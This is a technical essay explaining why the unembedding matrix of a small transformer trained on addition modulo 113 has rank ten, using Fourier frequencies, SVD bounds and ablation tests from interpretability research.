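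The unembedding also receives the outputs of the embedding and attention heads through the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. Deleting this bypass left the accuracy unchanged and raised the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, so nearly everything that decides the answer passes through W_L. W_L could have rank up to 113, so the architecture does not explain a rank of 10. The learning rate, weight decay and number of steps multiply to 40, so decay had erased the initial weights by the end of training, which makes the final weights the right ones to decompose.

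Each neuron's scale is still arbitrary, as in the three-matrix MLPs, because doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its column of W_L leaves the outputs unchanged. This rescaling changes the singular values of W_L and the exact size of any truncation error, but not the space of output directions that the columns span.

### Why five frequencies predict rank 10

The network treats addition modulo 113 as rotation around a circle. For a frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a and b by the sines and cosines of w_k a and w_k b, and the attention heads and MLP combine these into cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)). The score for each candidate answer c is then approximately a weighted sum of

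cos(w_k(a + b − c))

over the frequencies the network uses. Each of these waves reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would identify the answer in principle, but only by a small margin. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates the answers clearly. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

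The prediction about rank comes from the rule for the cosine of a difference. With θ = w_k(a + b) and φ = w_k c, each wave is

cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ

The MLP supplies cos θ and sin θ, which depend on a + b, and W_L supplies cos φ and sin φ, which depend on c. Let p_k be the column of 113 numbers cos(w_k c), one for each c, and let q_k be the matching column of sines. If the explanation is right, then

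W_L ≈ Σ_k (p_k g_kᵀ + q_k h_kᵀ)

where g_k and h_k are directions in the space of neuron activations. Five frequencies with two terms each give a rank of 10. The columns p_k and q_k are all perpendicular to one another, so none of them duplicates another.

The explanation predicts a rank of twice the number of frequencies, but not how many frequencies a network will use. Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starting points, and these used three or four frequencies, which implies a rank of 6 or 8. Mehendale and Chopra trained similar transformers that used about four frequencies, which fits the eight or nine directions that most of the matrices they tested needed.

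Evidence from outside W_L also supports the count of five frequencies in the main network. The embedding has six sizeable frequencies, but later parts of the network use only five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single one of those five explains more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

### The error

To measure the fit, Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of W_L down its columns, which splits each column into a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. They kept the ten components for the five frequencies. The remainder's Frobenius norm was below 0.55% of W_L's, so the ten components hold more than 99.997% of the energy. In a random matrix of the same shape, the five strongest frequencies would hold only about a tenth of the energy.

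The sines and cosines in this approximation depend only on the number 113 and the choice of frequencies, whereas a rank-10 SVD truncation uses the ten output directions that fit W_L most closely. Because this approximation has rank at most 10, the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem guarantees that the SVD truncation W_10 fits W_L at least as well, so the error of W_10 is also below 0.55%.

The theorem also implies that the eleventh singular value is at most 0.55% of the norm of W_L. The root mean square of the first ten is about 32% of the norm, more than 57 times as large. The drop is far sharper than in the smooth spectra where k depends mostly on the rule used to choose it.

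### Testing W_L and testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues ran several tests on the pairs they had not used for training, some of which concern W_L and some the wider explanation:

| Change | Test loss | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Keep only the activations along the ten neuron directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | W_L |
| Remove the activations along those directions | 5.27 | W_L |
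| Keep only the waves in a + b in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | What the MLP computes |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ | The wider explanation |
| Replace the outputs with five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | The wider explanation |

The first two changes are the functional test of W_L. Projecting the activations onto the ten directions g_k and h_k has the same effect as replacing W_L with a matrix of rank 10. Removing those directions raises the loss above 4.73, the loss from guessing uniformly. The ten directions are therefore sufficient and necessary for this task.

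The fall in loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ reflects a small change in the outputs. The log odds of the correct answer rise from about 15.2 to 15.9, and the network already answered almost every pair correctly. The fall is also weak evidence that the deleted part is useless on all pairs, because the test pairs exclude the training examples. A remnant of memorisation that helped only on the training examples would look harmful on the test pairs. Reporting the relative output change on all 12,769 pairs would show how closely the rank-10 version reproduces the network.

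The other tests concern the computation that W_L takes part in. If the MLP really computes waves in a + b, the activations along each of the ten directions should follow one such wave. The table gives the size of the wave in each direction and how much of the variance it explains:

| Frequency | Cosine: size | Variance explained | Sine: size | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 66.6 | 96.4% | 67.8 | 96.4% |
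| 52 | 63.0 | 97.4% | 64.5 | 98.2% |
| 41 | 44.8 | 97.0% | 44.5 | 97.0% |
| 14 | 44.1 | 93.2% | 44.1 | 93.5% |
| 35 | 42.2 | 96.8% | 41.8 | 96.5% |

Nanda and colleagues then fitted all the outputs, about 1.4 million numbers, with one coefficient for each of the five frequencies. The fit explained 95% of the variance. The unexplained 5% corresponds to a relative error of about 22%, so the formula for the outputs is much less exact than the rank-10 description of W_L.

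The 95% is better evidence for the explanation than the low loss of the fitted outputs, because it measures how closely the formula matches the network's own outputs. Any sufficiently large coefficients would give a low loss, since the formula contains a + b and therefore peaks at the correct answer by construction.

The frequency ablations remove waves in a and b from the final outputs. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The four networks with other starting points showed the same pattern. Removing all their key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. These results would be surprising if the network used some other method, but they do not test W_L alone, because the outputs also depend on every earlier matrix.

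The fit is not always this good. In another of their networks, trained on 80% of the pairs, the same formula explained only 64% of the output variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports 57% for a similar fit to a reference network trained on addition modulo 31.

Researchers have also revised the account of how these networks compute a + b. As sfeucht points out in *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, W_L does not show how they do this. Nanda and colleagues described the neurons as multiplying sines and cosines of a and b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead interprets the networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja,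 McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to the sum of one wave in a and one in b.

They also found that the neurons respond most strongly when a and b are close together, so the outputs depend on the difference between a and b as well as their sum. That could account for part of the variance that the cosine formula misses. None of these revisions changes the predicted rank of W_L, because ten output directions are enough as long as the scores are waves in c at five frequencies, however the earlier layers produce the coefficients. The low rank of W_L therefore can't be used to tell which account of the earlier layers is right.

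### What the SVD alone would have missed

A researcher who computed only the SVD of W_L would have found the sharp drop after ten directions, but might not have recognised the waves. The sine and cosine of one frequency have nearly equal strength, so the SVD can return any rotated pair of directions in the plane they span. This does little harm, because mixing a sine and a cosine of the same frequency gives another wave of that frequency, with a shifted phase.

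Mixing different frequencies is worse, and it can happen when their strengths are close, because small perturbations can mix singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal. The sizes in the table above suggest that this could happen in W_L. If the activations followed the waves exactly, these sizes would be proportional to the singular values of W_L weighted by its inputs. The values for frequencies 42 and 52 are separate from the rest, but the six values for 41, 14 and 35 lie within about 7% of each other. The small part of the activations that the waves do not explain could mix these six directions. A plot of one mixed vector against c would show an irregular sum of several waves.

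A standard energy cutoff could also split a frequency. With these strengths, the first nine directions hold about 94% of the input-weighted energy and the first eight about 88%, so a 90% cutoff keeps nine. If the tenth direction is the sine for frequency 35, what remains of that frequency is

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c))

with w = 2π·35/113. The useful wave is half as strong, and an equally strong new wave peaks at c = −(a + b), which is usually the wrong answer. The network might still answer correctly because of the other four frequencies, so accuracy alone could hide the mistake.

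575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published replication, shows how misleading the top directions can be, although its figures are for the token embedding, not W_L. Its transformer has the same design and was also trained on addition modulo 113. It learned four frequencies, and its embedding has eight similar singular values, which fall gradually from 6.19 to 4.63.

The top two components account for 30% of the variance. The strongest frequency accounts for 27.2% and the second strongest for 27.1%, so the top two components cannot span the plane of a single frequency. Either each component mixes several frequencies, or the two components belong to different frequencies. Either way, plotting one component against the other does not give a circle.

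575-lab found that such plots looked the same for an untrained network, one that had only memorised its training examples and one that had reached 100% test accuracy. When it projected the embedding onto each frequency's plane instead, all four circles appeared. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the signal in each plane oscillated at the expected frequency, compared with a baseline of about 50%.

The top four components do much better as a group than individually. They hold about 54% of the variance, based on the published singular values, which is the same as the two strongest frequencies combined. The SVD probably finds the right four-dimensional subspace but splits it into unhelpful directions.

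Even the number of directions can vary between runs. An earlier run with the same settings, random seed and data learned five frequencies instead of four, which 575-lab attributes to tiny differences in the order of GPU calculations. The method these networks learn uses two directions per frequency, so four frequencies give a rank of 8 and five give a rank of 10.

### Why this claim is stronger than most

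Most claims that a matrix is approximately rank k start with the spectrum and look for an explanation afterwards. For W_L, the explanation predicts a rank of ten, because it requires two directions per frequency and the same five frequencies can be identified independently from other parts of the network. A rank of 9 or 13 would have been evidence against this explanation. The functional tests show that the network works with these ten directions and fails without them.

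The choice of basis also doesn't depend on the SVD. Sines and cosines are natural for addition modulo 113 whatever the weights are, so the researchers did not have to interpret the singular vectors. They still had to choose the right basis for the task, as a related experiment shows.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies had applied the ordinary Fourier transform to such networks and concluded that they used all frequencies. Before applying the transform, Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm, the exponent that 3 needs to give each number modulo 113. This turns multiplication into addition, because multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents.

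In the new order, four frequencies stood out in the embedding, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the original order. The embedding's singular vectors also looked like noise until Nguyen reordered their entries, which turned several into recognisable waves. Reordering the rows of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so the spectrum could show that the embedding was concentrated in a few directions, but not what those directions represented.

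A researcher can usually run the functional test on a large language model, but only on a sample of inputs, whereas the modular-addition network has just 12,769 possible inputs and one can check them all. For a language model, researchers usually lack a mechanism that predicts the rank of a particular matrix and a basis that comes from the task. No one has a list of the features that an MLP in a language model should write, comparable to the sines and cosines here. Directions from a sparse autoencoder are an alternative to singular vectors, but they come from fitting the model's activations rather than from the task.

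Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks. In a later comment on *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda wrote that a small model on a clean algorithmic task had been unusually easy to interpret, and that even so, some of its details were still unexplained.
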